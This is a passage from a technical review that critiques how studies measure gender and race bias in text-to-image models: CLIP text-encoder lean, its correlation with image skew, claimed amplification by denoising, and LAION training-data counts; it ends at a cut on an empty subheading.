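Li and colleagues define the "total language bias" of an occupation as the average of its LBias scores over all groups. That average is always zero, because LBias already measures each distance from the mean. For "doctor" the two scores are +0.025 and −0.025, and for "nurse" they are +0.040 and −0.040. The definition is in the preprint, and Li and colleagues kept it in the version published at AAAI. The slip needn't affect their plot of occupations, whose axes run "towards male" and so evidently use the score for one group. A useful total would need absolute values or squares, as in BiasScore. (The loss they use to train their correction relies on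 the spread of the distances, which doesn't cancel.)

The same figure, in both versions, appears to list "author" and "claims appraiser" as male-biased and also as female-biased. A single prompt can't be closer to male than to female and also closer to female than to male, so either one of the lists contains mistakes or the lists combine results from different wordings.

Zhong and colleagues build their axis by summing the local directions for each occupation, after aligning the sign of each direction with that occupation's own lean. If this means reversing the direction for female-leaning occupations, then the direction for "nurse" points from male to female while the direction for "CEO" points from female to male, and the two partly cancel in the sum. The axis would then point toward men or women depending on which occupations are on the list.

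The projection also isn't centered. On an occupation's own axis, the midpoint between its male and female versions projects to zero if the two vectors have equal length. On an axis averaged over 16 occupations, it may not, so a prompt equally far from both versions could still have a positive score. Subtracting the midpoint before projecting would fix this.

*LightFair*'s score is always positive, so it can't distinguish a male lean from a female one. A more serious problem is that its averages use images from the generator under test. If Stable Diffusion draws female CEOs in a way that makes them harder to recognize as CEOs, their average embedding will be further from the text "CEO" even if the text encoder is unbiased. The score therefore combines bias from the text encoder with bias from the denoising network, although measuring the text was meant to separate the two.

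Real photographs avoid this. Kuchlous and colleagues collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images, then compared every picture with the words "doctor" and "nurse". For "doctor", the average similarity was 0.800 for the men and 0.780 for the women. For "nurse", it was 0.772 for the men and 0.833 for the women. The order reversed even though the pictures were the same for both words, so a difference in quality between the pictures of men and women can't explain the reversal.

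### Where is the neutral point?

In the CLIP table, teachers and librarians fall on the male side, although women hold most of these jobs in the United States. Zhong and colleagues, who also used CLIP, found that "teacher" leans female. Their prompts and formula were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they raise the possibility that equal distance isn't the right definition of neutral.

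One reason to doubt it is that CLIP may treat men as the default for people. Linguists call a plain form such as "nurse" unmarked, and a form that adds a detail, such as "male nurse", marked. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), as summarized by Balestri, found that CLIP tends to match white and male faces with the unmarked label "person", and other faces with labels that name a race or gender.

Wu and colleagues found the gender part of this pattern in text alone. They compared 418 neutral captions with their masculine and feminine versions. In the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average similarity was 0.931 to the masculine version and 0.909 to the feminine one. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, it was 0.982 to the masculine version and 0.980 to the feminine one. So sentences about "a person" also lean male, even when they don't mention a stereotyped occupation.

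For race, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP's embedding of each photo of a white face was closer to "a photo of a person" or to "a photo of a white person". The plain label was closer for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three datasets. The paper interprets this as a general preference for the plain label, but the 33% figure doesn't fit that interpretation. The comparison between groups is better evidence for a white default, because in two of the datasets the plain label was closer significantly less often for the other groups.

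Generated pictures also fit a male and white default. Balestri reports that in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled its pictures of light-skinned Western men. They measured the resemblance with CLIP, which they justified by saying that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same embeddings. That seems more like a reason for caution, because a bias in CLIP could then affect both the pictures and the measurement.

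Whether a male default is a confound or part of the lean depends on the question. It counts if we want to know whether "a doctor" pushes the generator toward men, even if the same push applies to every person. But to find out whether CLIP associates doctors in particular with men, we should first subtract the lean of "a person". The audits suggest that both kinds of push exist in the pictures, since generators exaggerate stereotypes and also add men across all occupations.

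The choice of baseline can reverse a result. The average $\Delta$ over the 12 occupations in the table is +0.018. If that were the baseline, professors would be neutral, while doctors, teachers and librarians would lean slightly female. There's no reason to treat the average of 12 hand-picked occupations as the true zero, but the change in sign shows that +0.015 for "doctor" is too small to interpret without some baseline.

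#### Unequal words

The similarities to the male versions range from 0.951 to 0.978, while those to the female versions range about twice as widely, from 0.918 to 0.973. Most of the variation between occupations therefore comes from how far the word "female" moves the prompt's embedding. A male default would explain this, because adding "male" to "firefighter" changes the embedding little if it already leans male.

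Word frequency is another possible explanation. CLIP had few examples of rare phrases to learn from, so a rare phrase might end up far from its neutral version for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. In written English, "female nurse" is rarer than "male nurse", so if rarity alone explained the distances, "female nurse" would be farther from "nurse". In the table it is closer. This suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation, although phrase counts in CLIP's training captions might differ from those in ordinary writing.

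Comparisons between occupations are more reliable than the sign of any single score. If "female" moves every prompt by the same extra amount, subtracting the $\Delta$ for "nurse" from the $\Delta$ for "doctor" removes that amount and leaves 0.037. So CLIP very probably places doctors further toward men than it places nurses, though it's unclear whether doctors lean male in absolute terms.

### Crowding, token positions and length

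All 24 similarities in the table are between 0.918 and 0.978. CLIP's text embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even prompts with quite different meanings can have a high cosine similarity, and a value such as 0.95 means little by itself. The ratio of two similarities is especially hard to interpret because it stays near 1 almost regardless of how strongly a prompt leans. In the table it ranges only from 0.977 for "nurse" to 1.057 for "firefighter".

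Crowding also makes it hard to compare encoders. In Wu and colleagues' results, the gap between the masculine and feminine similarities falls elevenfold, from 0.022 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.002 in the later versions, but the later encoder also places all these prompts much closer together. In cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), the feminine versions are about 32% further away than the masculine ones in version 1.4 and about 11% further in the later versions, so the lean shrank by much less than the raw gap did.

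A simple correction is to divide by the separation between the male and female versions:

$$\lambda(c) = \frac{\cos(f, f_m) - \cos(f, f_f)}{1 - \cos(f_m, f_f)}$$

For vectors of length 1, this value is 0 when the neutral prompt is equally far from both versions, 1 when its position along the line between them matches the male version, and −1 when it matches the female version. It is roughly +0.35 for "doctor", −0.45 for "nurse" and +0.9 for "firefighter". These leans look much larger than the raw gaps of 0.015 to 0.052. The correction makes the numbers comparable but doesn't determine where neutral should be.

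Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives 77 token vectors per prompt, with filler in the positions that a short prompt leaves empty. Comparing two sequences position by position is misleading when one prompt has an extra word. The vectors for "an image of a" are identical in all three prompts, because no position draws on later words, so they raise the similarity without carrying any information about gender. The inserted word then shifts the later words by one position, so "doctor" in the neutral prompt lines up with "male" in the attribute prompt. Wu and colleagues measured the embedding that enters cross-attention, and they replaced "person" with "man" or "woman", which avoids this misalignment. When a word has to be inserted, researchers can compare the prompts' vectors at "doctor", and likewise their vectors at the end marker.

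Demographic words also change the embedding less when the prompt is longer. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) took 36,562 written findings from chest X-rays and added each of 24 demographic descriptions, which combined three ages, two sexes and four races. They measured how much each addition changed the embedding from Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder. Embeddings of the shortest quarter of the texts (1 to 11 words) shifted 2.8 times as much as those of the longest quarter (29 to 59 words). The shift was roughly proportional to length to the power −0.67, so doubling the length of a text reduced the shift by a little over a third.

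Truncation can't explain this, since fewer than 0.02% of the prompts exceeded CLIP's 77-token limit. Hidden demographic clues in the medical wording don't seem to explain it either. Ibrahim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a patient's sex from the texts without demographic words, and their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

X-ray findings are very different from occupation prompts, so the factor of 2.8 may not carry over. But something similar probably happens with "a doctor" and "a doctor examining an elderly patient in a crowded ward". A smaller $\Delta$ for the longer prompt wouldn't by itself mean that the added context had made the encoder fairer.

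### Controls for a sound test

A test that allows for these problems would need several controls:

- Measure the vectors that the generator actually receives. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 that means the token vectors, and for FLUX.1 it means the output of T5 as well as CLIP's pooled vector.
- Repeat each comparison with many sentences of similar length, and report the spread. Kuchlous and colleagues' table has one figure per occupation and no spread, so we can't tell whether +0.015 for "doctor" would survive a change of wording.
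- Try more than one pair of attribute words, such as "man" and "woman" alongside "male" and "female". This is even more important for race, because "white" and "black" are also colors.
- Run the same test on "a person" and other general words, and report the lean both with and without that baseline subtracted.
- Insert words unrelated to gender, such as "tall" or "friendly". If "tall doctor" is as far from "doctor" as "female doctor" is, most of that distance probably has little to do with gender.
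- Keep the sign of the score, and divide by the separation between the groups before comparing different encoders or prompts of different lengths.
- If the measure uses pictures, use a fixed set of photographs for every occupation, with similar clothing and backgrounds for men and women.

None of the studies discussed here used all of these controls. They most often left out the baseline. Omitting it matters most for occupations near the middle of the table, where a small shift in the neutral point changes which way the prompt appears to lean.

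## Correlation studies: does the lean in the text match the skew in the images?

If a lean in the text causes skew in the images, occupations whose prompts lean further toward men should produce more pictures of men. Five studies have compared lean and skew occupation by occupation. The previous section described the measures from four of them. The fifth, *MoESD* (Wang and Specia, 2024), tested whether the majority gender in the images can be predicted from the text encoder alone.

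| Study | Generator | Occupations compared | Images or videos each | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 150 | 100 | most occupations male on both measures |
| Kuchlous and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 146 | existing set of portraits | "mild correlation" |
| *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion | 80 | 500 | clear upward trend |
| Wang and Specia | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 153 | 250 | right majority for 72% |
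| Zhong and colleagues | Open-Sora (video) | 4 | 100 | same direction in all four |

All five studies found some agreement, but the evidence is old for this field. Apart from Open-Sora, the generators they tested are versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and none of the studies covers FLUX.1 or Qwen-Image. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), a survey, found that researchers tested Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 most often, so the narrow choice of models isn't unique to these five studies.

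### Predicting the majority gender

Wang and Specia used published counts of men and women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, with 250 images for each of 153 occupations. They labeled an occupation male if more than half of its images showed men, and female otherwise. They tried to predict that label from the prompt's embedding alone.

Their simplest rule picks whichever attribute prompt has the higher cosine similarity to the neutral prompt. It was right for 72% of occupations, or about 110 of them. That is far better than chance, but it may be little better than always answering "male", a baseline Wang and Specia don't report. If men were the majority in 70% of the occupations, always answering "male" would score 70% without using the embeddings.

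Euclidean distance, the measure of closeness Li and colleagues use, predicts the majority correctly only 27% of the time. Since there are only two choices, reversing its predictions would make them right 73% of the time. The calculation probably treated a larger distance as greater similarity. If so, distance and cosine similarity predict the majority about equally well.

Wang and Specia also developed a more elaborate rule, which got 79% right. It uses a matrix that suppresses the directions in which male and female versions of prompts differ. They apply the matrix to the neutral prompt and measure how much its similarity to the male and female versions changes. If the similarity to the male version changes more, they infer that the neutral prompt leaned male.

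They chose the matrix's strength setting by checking which value best matched the image counts, then scored the rule on those same counts. The rule beats plain cosine similarity by about 11 occupations, and some of that gain probably comes from this tuning. The best setting was 4,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and 100 for version 2.1's, so the rule doesn't transfer between encoders without adjustment. They also used image counts from version 1.5 to tune the setting for version 2.1.

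The elaborate rule got 32 occupations wrong, including "doctor", "lawyer" and "firefighter". Wang and Specia attribute most of the errors to occupations that are fairly neutral or have names of two or more words. The length of the name could explain the error for "insurance agent", but "firefighter" is a single word and had the largest male lean of the 12 occupations in Kuchlous and colleagues' table. Whether an occupation's lean matches its images evidently depends on which measure of lean the researcher picks.

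For skin tone, the same approach was right for 68% of occupations. This is the only result among the five studies that isn't about gender, and it is hard to interpret. A vision-language model labeled the faces and used only "light" and "dark", although "medium" was also an option. Since Stable Diffusion generates mostly light-skinned people, predicting "light" for every occupation might have done as well or better.

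### Lean against skew

Counting correct directions treats an occupation with 51% men the same as one with 99%. A scatter plot of lean against skew uses more of the information, and the correlation doesn't depend on the choice of neutral point, which was a problem in the previous section. If every prompt about a person leans male by the same extra amount, all the points shift together and the correlation stays the same. The 72% figure can change, because moving the neutral point changes which occupations count as leaning male.

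Li and colleagues made such a plot but didn't report a correlation coefficient. They describe most occupations as falling in the area where both the text and the images favor men, which doesn't establish a correlation. A general male default in both the encoder and the denoising network would put most occupations there even if those with the largest lean in the text had images no more skewed than the rest.

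They conclude that language bias and diffusion bias are "mutually reinforcing". In the generator they tested, diffusion bias can't affect language bias, because the text encoder finishes running before the first denoising step and nothing in the image alters the embedding. Their narrower conclusion, that the lean is one direct cause of the skew, is possible, but the plot can't establish it.

The skew in their images was also close to its maximum. Stable Diffusion 1.5's average gender BiasScore was 0.447 out of a possible 0.5, so about 95% of the images for an average occupation showed the same gender. When nearly every occupation is close to 0% or 100% men, a plot can show whether the text and images lean the same way, but it can't show much about whether a larger lean in the text goes with a larger skew in the images.

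Wang and Specia measured the same quantity for the same model over 153 occupations and got only 0.281, which corresponds to an average majority of 78%. Their prompts asked for "a photo of the face of" someone rather than "an image of" someone, and this may have contributed to the lower figure, as may differences in labelling. The skew, like the lean, is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and a correlation between them applies to a particular set of prompts and labels.

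Kuchlous and colleagues compared the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "nurse" with those of its male and female versions, such as "nurse, man", and divided the male similarity by the female one. For the images, they used portraits of 146 professions that Luccioni and colleagues had made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and classified them as men or women with CLIP ViT-B/32. They describe the correlation between the text ratios and the gender split in the portraits as mild.

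Using CLIP to label the images could inflate that correlation. If CLIP associates mechanics with men, its text embedding of "mechanic" will lean male, and it may also label an ambiguous figure in overalls as a man. The same bias would then shift both the text and image measurements toward male, whatever the generator produced. The survey lists several other evaluations that label gender with CLIP, so this problem could affect those comparisons too.

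Other errors make the correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in measured lean came from accidents of wording, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57. This noise is likely because Kuchlous and colleagues used one wording per profession, and not the wording of a full portrait prompt. A mild correlation could therefore understate a strong relationship, or it could come partly from the labels. Using several wordings and having people label the portraits would help distinguish these possibilities.

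*LightFair* has more images per occupation, so it estimates skew more precisely. But it measures lean using the generator's own pictures, so the denoising network affects both measurements, and the two could correlate even if the text encoder treated men and women alike.

Both axes also leave out direction, so an occupation whose text leaned strongly toward women but whose images showed only men would appear in the same corner of the plot as one that was strongly male on both. In the paper's separate plots for "CEO" and "nurse", "CEO" is closer to pictures of men and "nurse" is closer to pictures of women, as expected. For the other occupations, the trend shows only that a large lean goes with a large skew.

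Zhong and colleagues calculated gender-leaning scores for 16 occupations but checked only four in generated videos: CEO, doctor, nurse and teacher. In the prompts, the person simply "is working". Most of the CEOs and doctors were men, and most of the nurses and teachers were women, which matched the scores.

Four points are too few for a useful correlation. If lean and skew were unrelated and each direction were equally likely, all four would match one time in 16. Many sources of information about gender would also predict the same result, because these occupations have familiar stereotypes. The match depends on the measure, too. In Kuchlous and colleagues' table, "teacher" had exactly the same male lean as "doctor", so that measure would have predicted the wrong direction for teachers in these videos.

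Zhong and colleagues also generated 100 videos per gender for each occupation with "male" or "female" in the prompt, and the people shown consistently matched the word. They conclude from the two results that the text is the primary source of bias. The second result shows that text can control gender in Open-Sora, but it doesn't show that the much smaller difference within a neutral prompt makes most of the generated CEOs male.

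#### Clusters of occupations

Wang and Specia took the eight occupations with the most male images and the eight with the most female images, and plotted their text embeddings in two dimensions. The two groups were clearly separated for the encoders of both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because plumbers and nurses differ in much more than gender, and an encoder could separate building trades from care work by topic alone. Comparing each occupation with its own attribute prompts avoids this problem. Choosing the extremes also leaves out the occupations in the middle, where a boundary would be harder to find.

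### One caption in three versions

Wu and colleagues instead followed the same prompts from the text to the finished image. They wrote each prompt in a neutral, a feminine and a masculine version, for example with "person", "woman" and "man". They started all the images in each set of three from the same random noise, so differences between the images come from the changed word.

There were nearly 73,000 of these triplets. Most came from four collections of image captions, and 811 came from sentences about professions that ChatGPT had written. Wu and colleagues ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, then measured whether the neutral version was closer to the masculine or the feminine one at three points:

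- **Prompt space:** the text embedding that enters the denoising network.
- **Denoising space:** the compressed picture after the last denoising step.
- **Image space:** the finished picture, which they compared in six ways, from pixel structure to the outputs of image-recognition networks.

One of those networks, DINO, learned from images without captions, so it can't have picked up CLIP's associations between words and pictures. The table gives the results for the 418 triplets from one caption collection, GCC, with five images per prompt. Each cell shows the neutral version's similarity to the masculine version, then to the feminine one, and the difference between the two similarities.

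| Model | Prompt space | Denoising space | Image space (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.931, 0.909 (gap 0.022) | 0.798, 0.770 (gap 0.028) | 0.576, 0.543 (gap 0.033) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.982, 0.980 (gap 0.002) | 0.790, 0.767 (gap 0.023) | 0.581, 0.545 (gap 0.036) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.982, 0.980 (gap 0.002) | 0.782, 0.755 (gap 0.027) | 0.566, 0.527 (gap 0.039) |

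In this collection, the neutral version was closer to the masculine one at every stage in all three models. Wu and colleagues also ran an object detector on the images and found that the objects in neutral pictures were more like those in masculine pictures than those in feminine ones, across all five sets of prompts and all three models. For example, feminine prompts produced more children and food, while masculine prompts produced more sports players.

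To check that the result wasn't due to chance in the starting noise, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate images from one caption, about a person watching falling balloons, with 1,000 different starting noises. The images had a DINO similarity of 0.625 to the masculine pictures and 0.557 to the feminine ones. That gap of 0.068 is nearly twice the average for the collection, although the gap in the text was only 0.001.

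#### Text gaps and image gaps

Between versions 1.4 and 2.0, the gap in prompt space fell from 0.022 to 0.002, but the DINO gap in the images didn't shrink. If the raw prompt-space gap measured how strongly the text pushes images toward men, the DINO gap should have fallen too, unless something else in the new model offset the drop.

One reason for the mismatch is crowding, where an encoder's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. If the same large vector were added to every embedding, all the cosine similarities would approach 1 and the gaps between them would shrink toward zero. But the differences between the embeddings would not change, and a denoising network trained on the shifted embeddings could learn to ignore the added vector. The embeddings would carry as much information about gender as before, despite the much smaller gap.

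The denoising network in each version was trained to use its own encoder's output, so even a numerically small difference in that output can have a large effect. Raw gaps from different encoders therefore can't be compared, and a smaller gap in a newer encoder isn't evidence that it is fairer.

Crowding may not explain everything. Cosine distance partly corrects for it, but by that measure the extra distance to the feminine captions still fell from 32% to about 11%. The image gap, calculated the same way from the DINO results, did not shrink (8% and 9%). Either the correction is inadequate, or much of the image gap comes from the denoising network rather than the lean in the text.

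#### Exceptions

Wu and colleagues write that the same trend holds in all the datasets, but their supplementary results contain exceptions. For the profession sentences, the text gap disappears in versions 2.0 and 2.1, where the neutral prompts have a similarity of 0.85783 to the masculine version and 0.85784 to the feminine one. The images from the neutral prompts still resemble the masculine images more, with DINO gaps of 0.019 and 0.027.

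The images are skewed but the text appears to have no lean, probably because of a flaw in the text measurement. Unlike the caption sets, the profession set adds "male" or "female" before the job title, which misaligns the later token positions. That would explain why its similarities are near 0.86 while the captions' are near 0.98, and an effect that large could easily hide a small lean.

The image results also vary, depending on which encoder is used to compare the pictures. When Wu and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder, neutral pictures were slightly closer to the feminine ones for all three models in two caption collections, COCO and Flickr30k. With DINO, the same neutral pictures were closer to the masculine ones. The masculine tendency is therefore common across their measures but not universal.

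#### Resemblance isn't a count of people

The triplet study also doesn't measure skew directly, because nobody counted the men and women in the neutral pictures. If most of those pictures show men, they will probably resemble the masculine versions. But they could also resemble them because "woman" changes the clothing, background or framing more than "man" does.

The survey separates these two effects: a neutral prompt can produce unequal numbers of men and women, and a gendered word can change the rest of the scene. Measuring similarity between whole images combines them. If Wu and colleagues had labelled the people in the neutral images, they could have tested whether captions with a larger male lean produce more men, which is what the occupation studies test.

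They conclude that gender bias "originates from the text embedding" and persists through the later stages. The text is the first stage they measured, so any difference found there will look like the origin. The results show a difference in the same direction at successive stages, but not how much of the later difference the earlier one caused.

### Does the denoising network amplify the lean?

*LightFair* goes further and argues that the denoising network makes the text encoder's bias larger. To support this, it compares two gaps for six occupations:

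$$D_{\text{text}} = \left|\cos(f,f_m)-\cos(f,f_f)\right|, \qquad D_{\text{image}} = \left|\cos(\bar v,\bar v_m)-\cos(\bar v,\bar v_f)\right|$$

The text gap uses the text embeddings of the neutral, male and female prompts, while the image gap uses the average embeddings of the pictures each prompt produces, with $\bar v$ for the neutral prompt. The image gap was larger, and *LightFair* interprets the increase as amplification.

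The two gaps are on different scales, however. Suppose a share $p$ of the pictures from the neutral prompt show men, and that these men and women look like the ones from the attribute prompts. Then $\bar v$ is a mixture, $p\,\bar v_m + (1-p)\,\bar v_f$. If the male and female averages have the same length and point in fairly similar directions, the image gap is approximately

$$D_{\text{image}} \approx |2p-1|\,\bigl(1-\cos(\bar v_m,\bar v_f)\bigr)$$

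The first factor is twice the BiasScore. The second is the separation between pictures of men and pictures of women, which does not depend on how many of each the neutral prompt produces. A generator can have a large image gap simply because CLIP embeds its pictures of men and women far apart.

For "doctor", Kuchlous and colleagues' figures give a text gap of 0.015 and a separation of about 0.043 between the male and female prompts. If 90% of the generated doctors were men and the separation between the male and female pictures were 0.2, the image gap would be 0.16, almost 11 times the text gap. Nearly a factor of five in that ratio would come from the wider separation alone.

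Dividing each gap by its own separation removes that factor. In the example, this leaves 0.35 for the text and 0.8 for the images. The larger image value doesn't by itself show amplification, because the two numbers measure different things. The text value is the position of one point between two others, while the image value comes from the shares of men and women in a set of pictures. An image value of 0.35 would require 67.5% men, but an embedding 35% of the way from the midpoint to "male doctor" doesn't imply that a faithful network would draw that share.

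In the triplet study, the ratio of the DINO gap to the text gap is 1.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 18 for version 2.0. If this ratio measured amplification, the newer denoising network would amplify bias 12 times as strongly, which is hard to believe when the image gaps are almost the same. A change in the encoder's scale is a much simpler explanation.

Classifier-free guidance, for instance, could still plausibly amplify a small preference for one gender into a large majority. A clean test would keep the prompt and its embedding fixed, increase the guidance strength and count the people of each gender at each setting. If the majority grew, the increase would have to come from the denoising process, which *LightFair*'s comparison doesn't isolate.

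### A common cause

Even a strong correlation with careful labels would leave the cause uncertain. If most captioned pictures of mechanics show men, CLIP can learn to place "mechanic" nearer to "male mechanic", and the denoising network can separately learn to draw mechanics as men. The two biases would then be correlated across occupations even if the denoising network did not use CLIP's lean.

Wang and Specia also tested a Sentence Transformer, a separate language model that turns sentences into vectors. Stable Diffusion doesn't use this model, so its embeddings can't have influenced the images. Yet it predicted the majority gender for 70% of the occupations, compared with 72% for cosine similarity in Stable Diffusion's own encoder.

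The comparison is imperfect because they reported the better of two prompt formats for the Sentence Transformer. Both scores might also be close to the score from always answering "male". But the comparison shows that embeddings can predict the skew in the images without having caused it. A language model that has learned common stereotypes about jobs can make similar predictions because the images contain the same stereotypes.

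The lean might still explain some of the skew that the training images don't. A study could test this by comparing occupations with similar shares of men in the generator's training images and checking whether prompts for those with a larger male lean yield more images of men. None of these studies adjusted for that share.

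## Training-data studies: what the captions and pictures already contain

Researchers can check whether a text encoder's lean explains anything beyond what a generator's training pictures already explain only if they know how often those pictures show men in each occupation. Few companies release the data needed for this count, but Stable Diffusion's denoising network learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web.

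The text encoders are harder to trace because OpenAI never released the training data for the original CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x. The OpenCLIP ViT-H encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.x was trained on LAION-2B, according to *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B, and it also supplied the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. So the encoder and the denoising network learned from much the same material in version 2.1, but from separate web scrapes in version 1.5.

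In both cases, each network could have learned the same stereotypes on its own, so a shared skew doesn't show that one network passed it to the other.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), who also ran the audit of 3,217 prompts, labelled the people in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller release. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they recovered about 376 million of its pictures and ran a person detector that drew a box around each person it found. They dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels for such small figures were unreliable. That left 199,931,986 boxes.

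The researchers had three vision-language models label the gender in a sample of three million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They then picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained a classifier on most of them. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. These were easier than average, since the three models had mostly agreed on them, so the classifier's scores on two other datasets with human labels (95% and 90%) are probably better estimates of its accuracy. Two people also labelled 648 pictures and never disagreed with the classifier about male versus female, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

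The race labels were much less certain. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.638 between the classifier and the two people, and only 0.654 between the two people. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because people don't always agree on the right label.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, while more than half have no clear race label. Girrbach and colleagues think the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It may contribute, but men are only about 55% of the people labeled male or female, which is too small a majority to explain by itself why 76% of the people in Gupta and Brown's images were men.

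### What the 60–70% result means

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the data with the models word by word. They used 2,261 social categories from a study of image search, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and 356 words from the list in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. Every word appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the pictures that have it in their captions and show only men or only women, then calculated the share that show women.

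For CLIP, they measured whether the word's text embedding was closer to pictures of women or of men. With $F$ and $M$ for the two sets of pictures, the score for a word $c$ is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word, aiming for 100 usable images per word, and counted the women.

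In a linear fit for the social categories, women's share in the data predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's scores, depending on the test pictures, and 64% and 63% of the variation for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarize this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. The fit was weaker for the other word list, which includes many adjectives that often describe things other than people. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who aren't white.

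The 60–70% is the share of the variation between words that the training data predicts, not the share of the skew that comes from the data. If, for every word, a generator produced 20 percentage points fewer women than the data contained, the data would predict 100% of the variation, even though the generator had added a large male skew of its own. The result shows only that words with more women in the training pictures tend to produce more women in the output.

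Girrbach and colleagues' supplementary results suggest that something pushes the output toward men. Many words whose training pictures show mostly women still produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion. In CLIP, words that appeared about equally often with men and women tended to lean male. The researchers also suspect that Stable Diffusion exaggerates moderate majorities, pushing gender shares toward 0% or 100%. But a more flexible curve predicted only one to three percentage points more of the variation, so a simple curve can't explain much of the remaining 30–40%.

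Indirect associations are a more likely source. "Pilot" could pick up a male association from "engine" if the two words often appear together and "engine" usually comes with pictures of men. The researchers would have missed this because they counted only direct pairings. Part of the remainder is probably measurement error, especially since Stable Diffusion was trained on a later and larger LAION release than the one they labelled.

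#### Pictures and text may lean differently

The CLIP score compares words with pictures, so it depends on both the text encoder and the image encoder. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) tested the two encoders separately and found a strong association between gender and science in the text embeddings, but a weak one in the opposite direction in the image embeddings. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing only CLIP's image encoder removed the gender gap on one test about as well as debiasing both encoders did.

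Girrbach and colleagues showed that CLIP's associations between words and pictures follow its training data. A neutral prompt's lean toward one attribute prompt probably follows the data too, but they didn't measure it.

### Captions that leave gender out

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that comparing training pictures with generated ones is often the wrong way to judge whether a generator amplifies an imbalance, because captions and neutral prompts are different kinds of text. Under that comparison, a generator seems to amplify the imbalance if women are a quarter of the engineers in its training pictures but only a tenth of the engineers it generates.

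They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. With $G$ for the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ for the percentage in the training pictures, they defined amplification as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Engineers score 40 − 25, or 15 points. Averaged over occupations and four prompts, the score for version 1.4 depended heavily on which captions the researchers compared with the prompts:

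| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| The captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

People tend to state gender in captions when it is unexpected, just as they write "male nurse". In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If 75 of 100 pictured mechanics were men, removing the pictures whose captions state gender would leave about 52 men and 8 women, raising the men's share from 75% to 87%. A generator that had learned its data perfectly would then draw 87% men for "a mechanic", without any amplification. For engineers, women were 40% of the pictures whose captions stated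 gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't, which matches the 10% in the generated images.

The same habit could bias a text encoder. CLIP also learns what "mechanic" means without a stated gender from captions that don't state one, and those captions are paired with pictures of men even more often than mechanic captions are overall.

This part of the argument is often overlooked. A survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cites the drop in the share of women from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, although Seshadri and colleagues used it to show how a simple comparison can mislead.

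Still, their results don't rule out amplification. They left out occupations where the majority gender differed between the training pictures and the output, where a general male default would be easiest to see. They acknowledge that the separate language model they used to choose similar captions may be biased toward ones that fit stereotypes. The 0.68 is also low partly because many captions state the gender, which the generator matched 98% of the time. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05. Even with the closest matching, amplification was 8.72 points for prompts beginning "A portrait photo of", compared with 1.11 for those beginning "A photo of the face of".

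Girrbach and colleagues' evidence that Stable Diffusion exaggerates majorities has the same weakness as the 12.57 figure, because they counted every caption containing a given word, including captions that stated gender. Repeating their analysis using only captions that don't state gender would show how much of the exaggeration remains.

Whether a generator amplifies the skew in its training data also depends on the settings used to generate the images, even for one trained model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a diffusion model on faces labelled "young" or "old", where nearly all the young faces were women and nearly all the old ones were men. With weak guidance, the output could be less skewed than the data, and with strong guidance it was more skewed. The model took class labels and had no text encoder, so guidance can amplify a skew without one.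 In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of denoising steps moved the men's share of lawyers between 94.9% and 98.7%.

#### Ordinary captions as prompts

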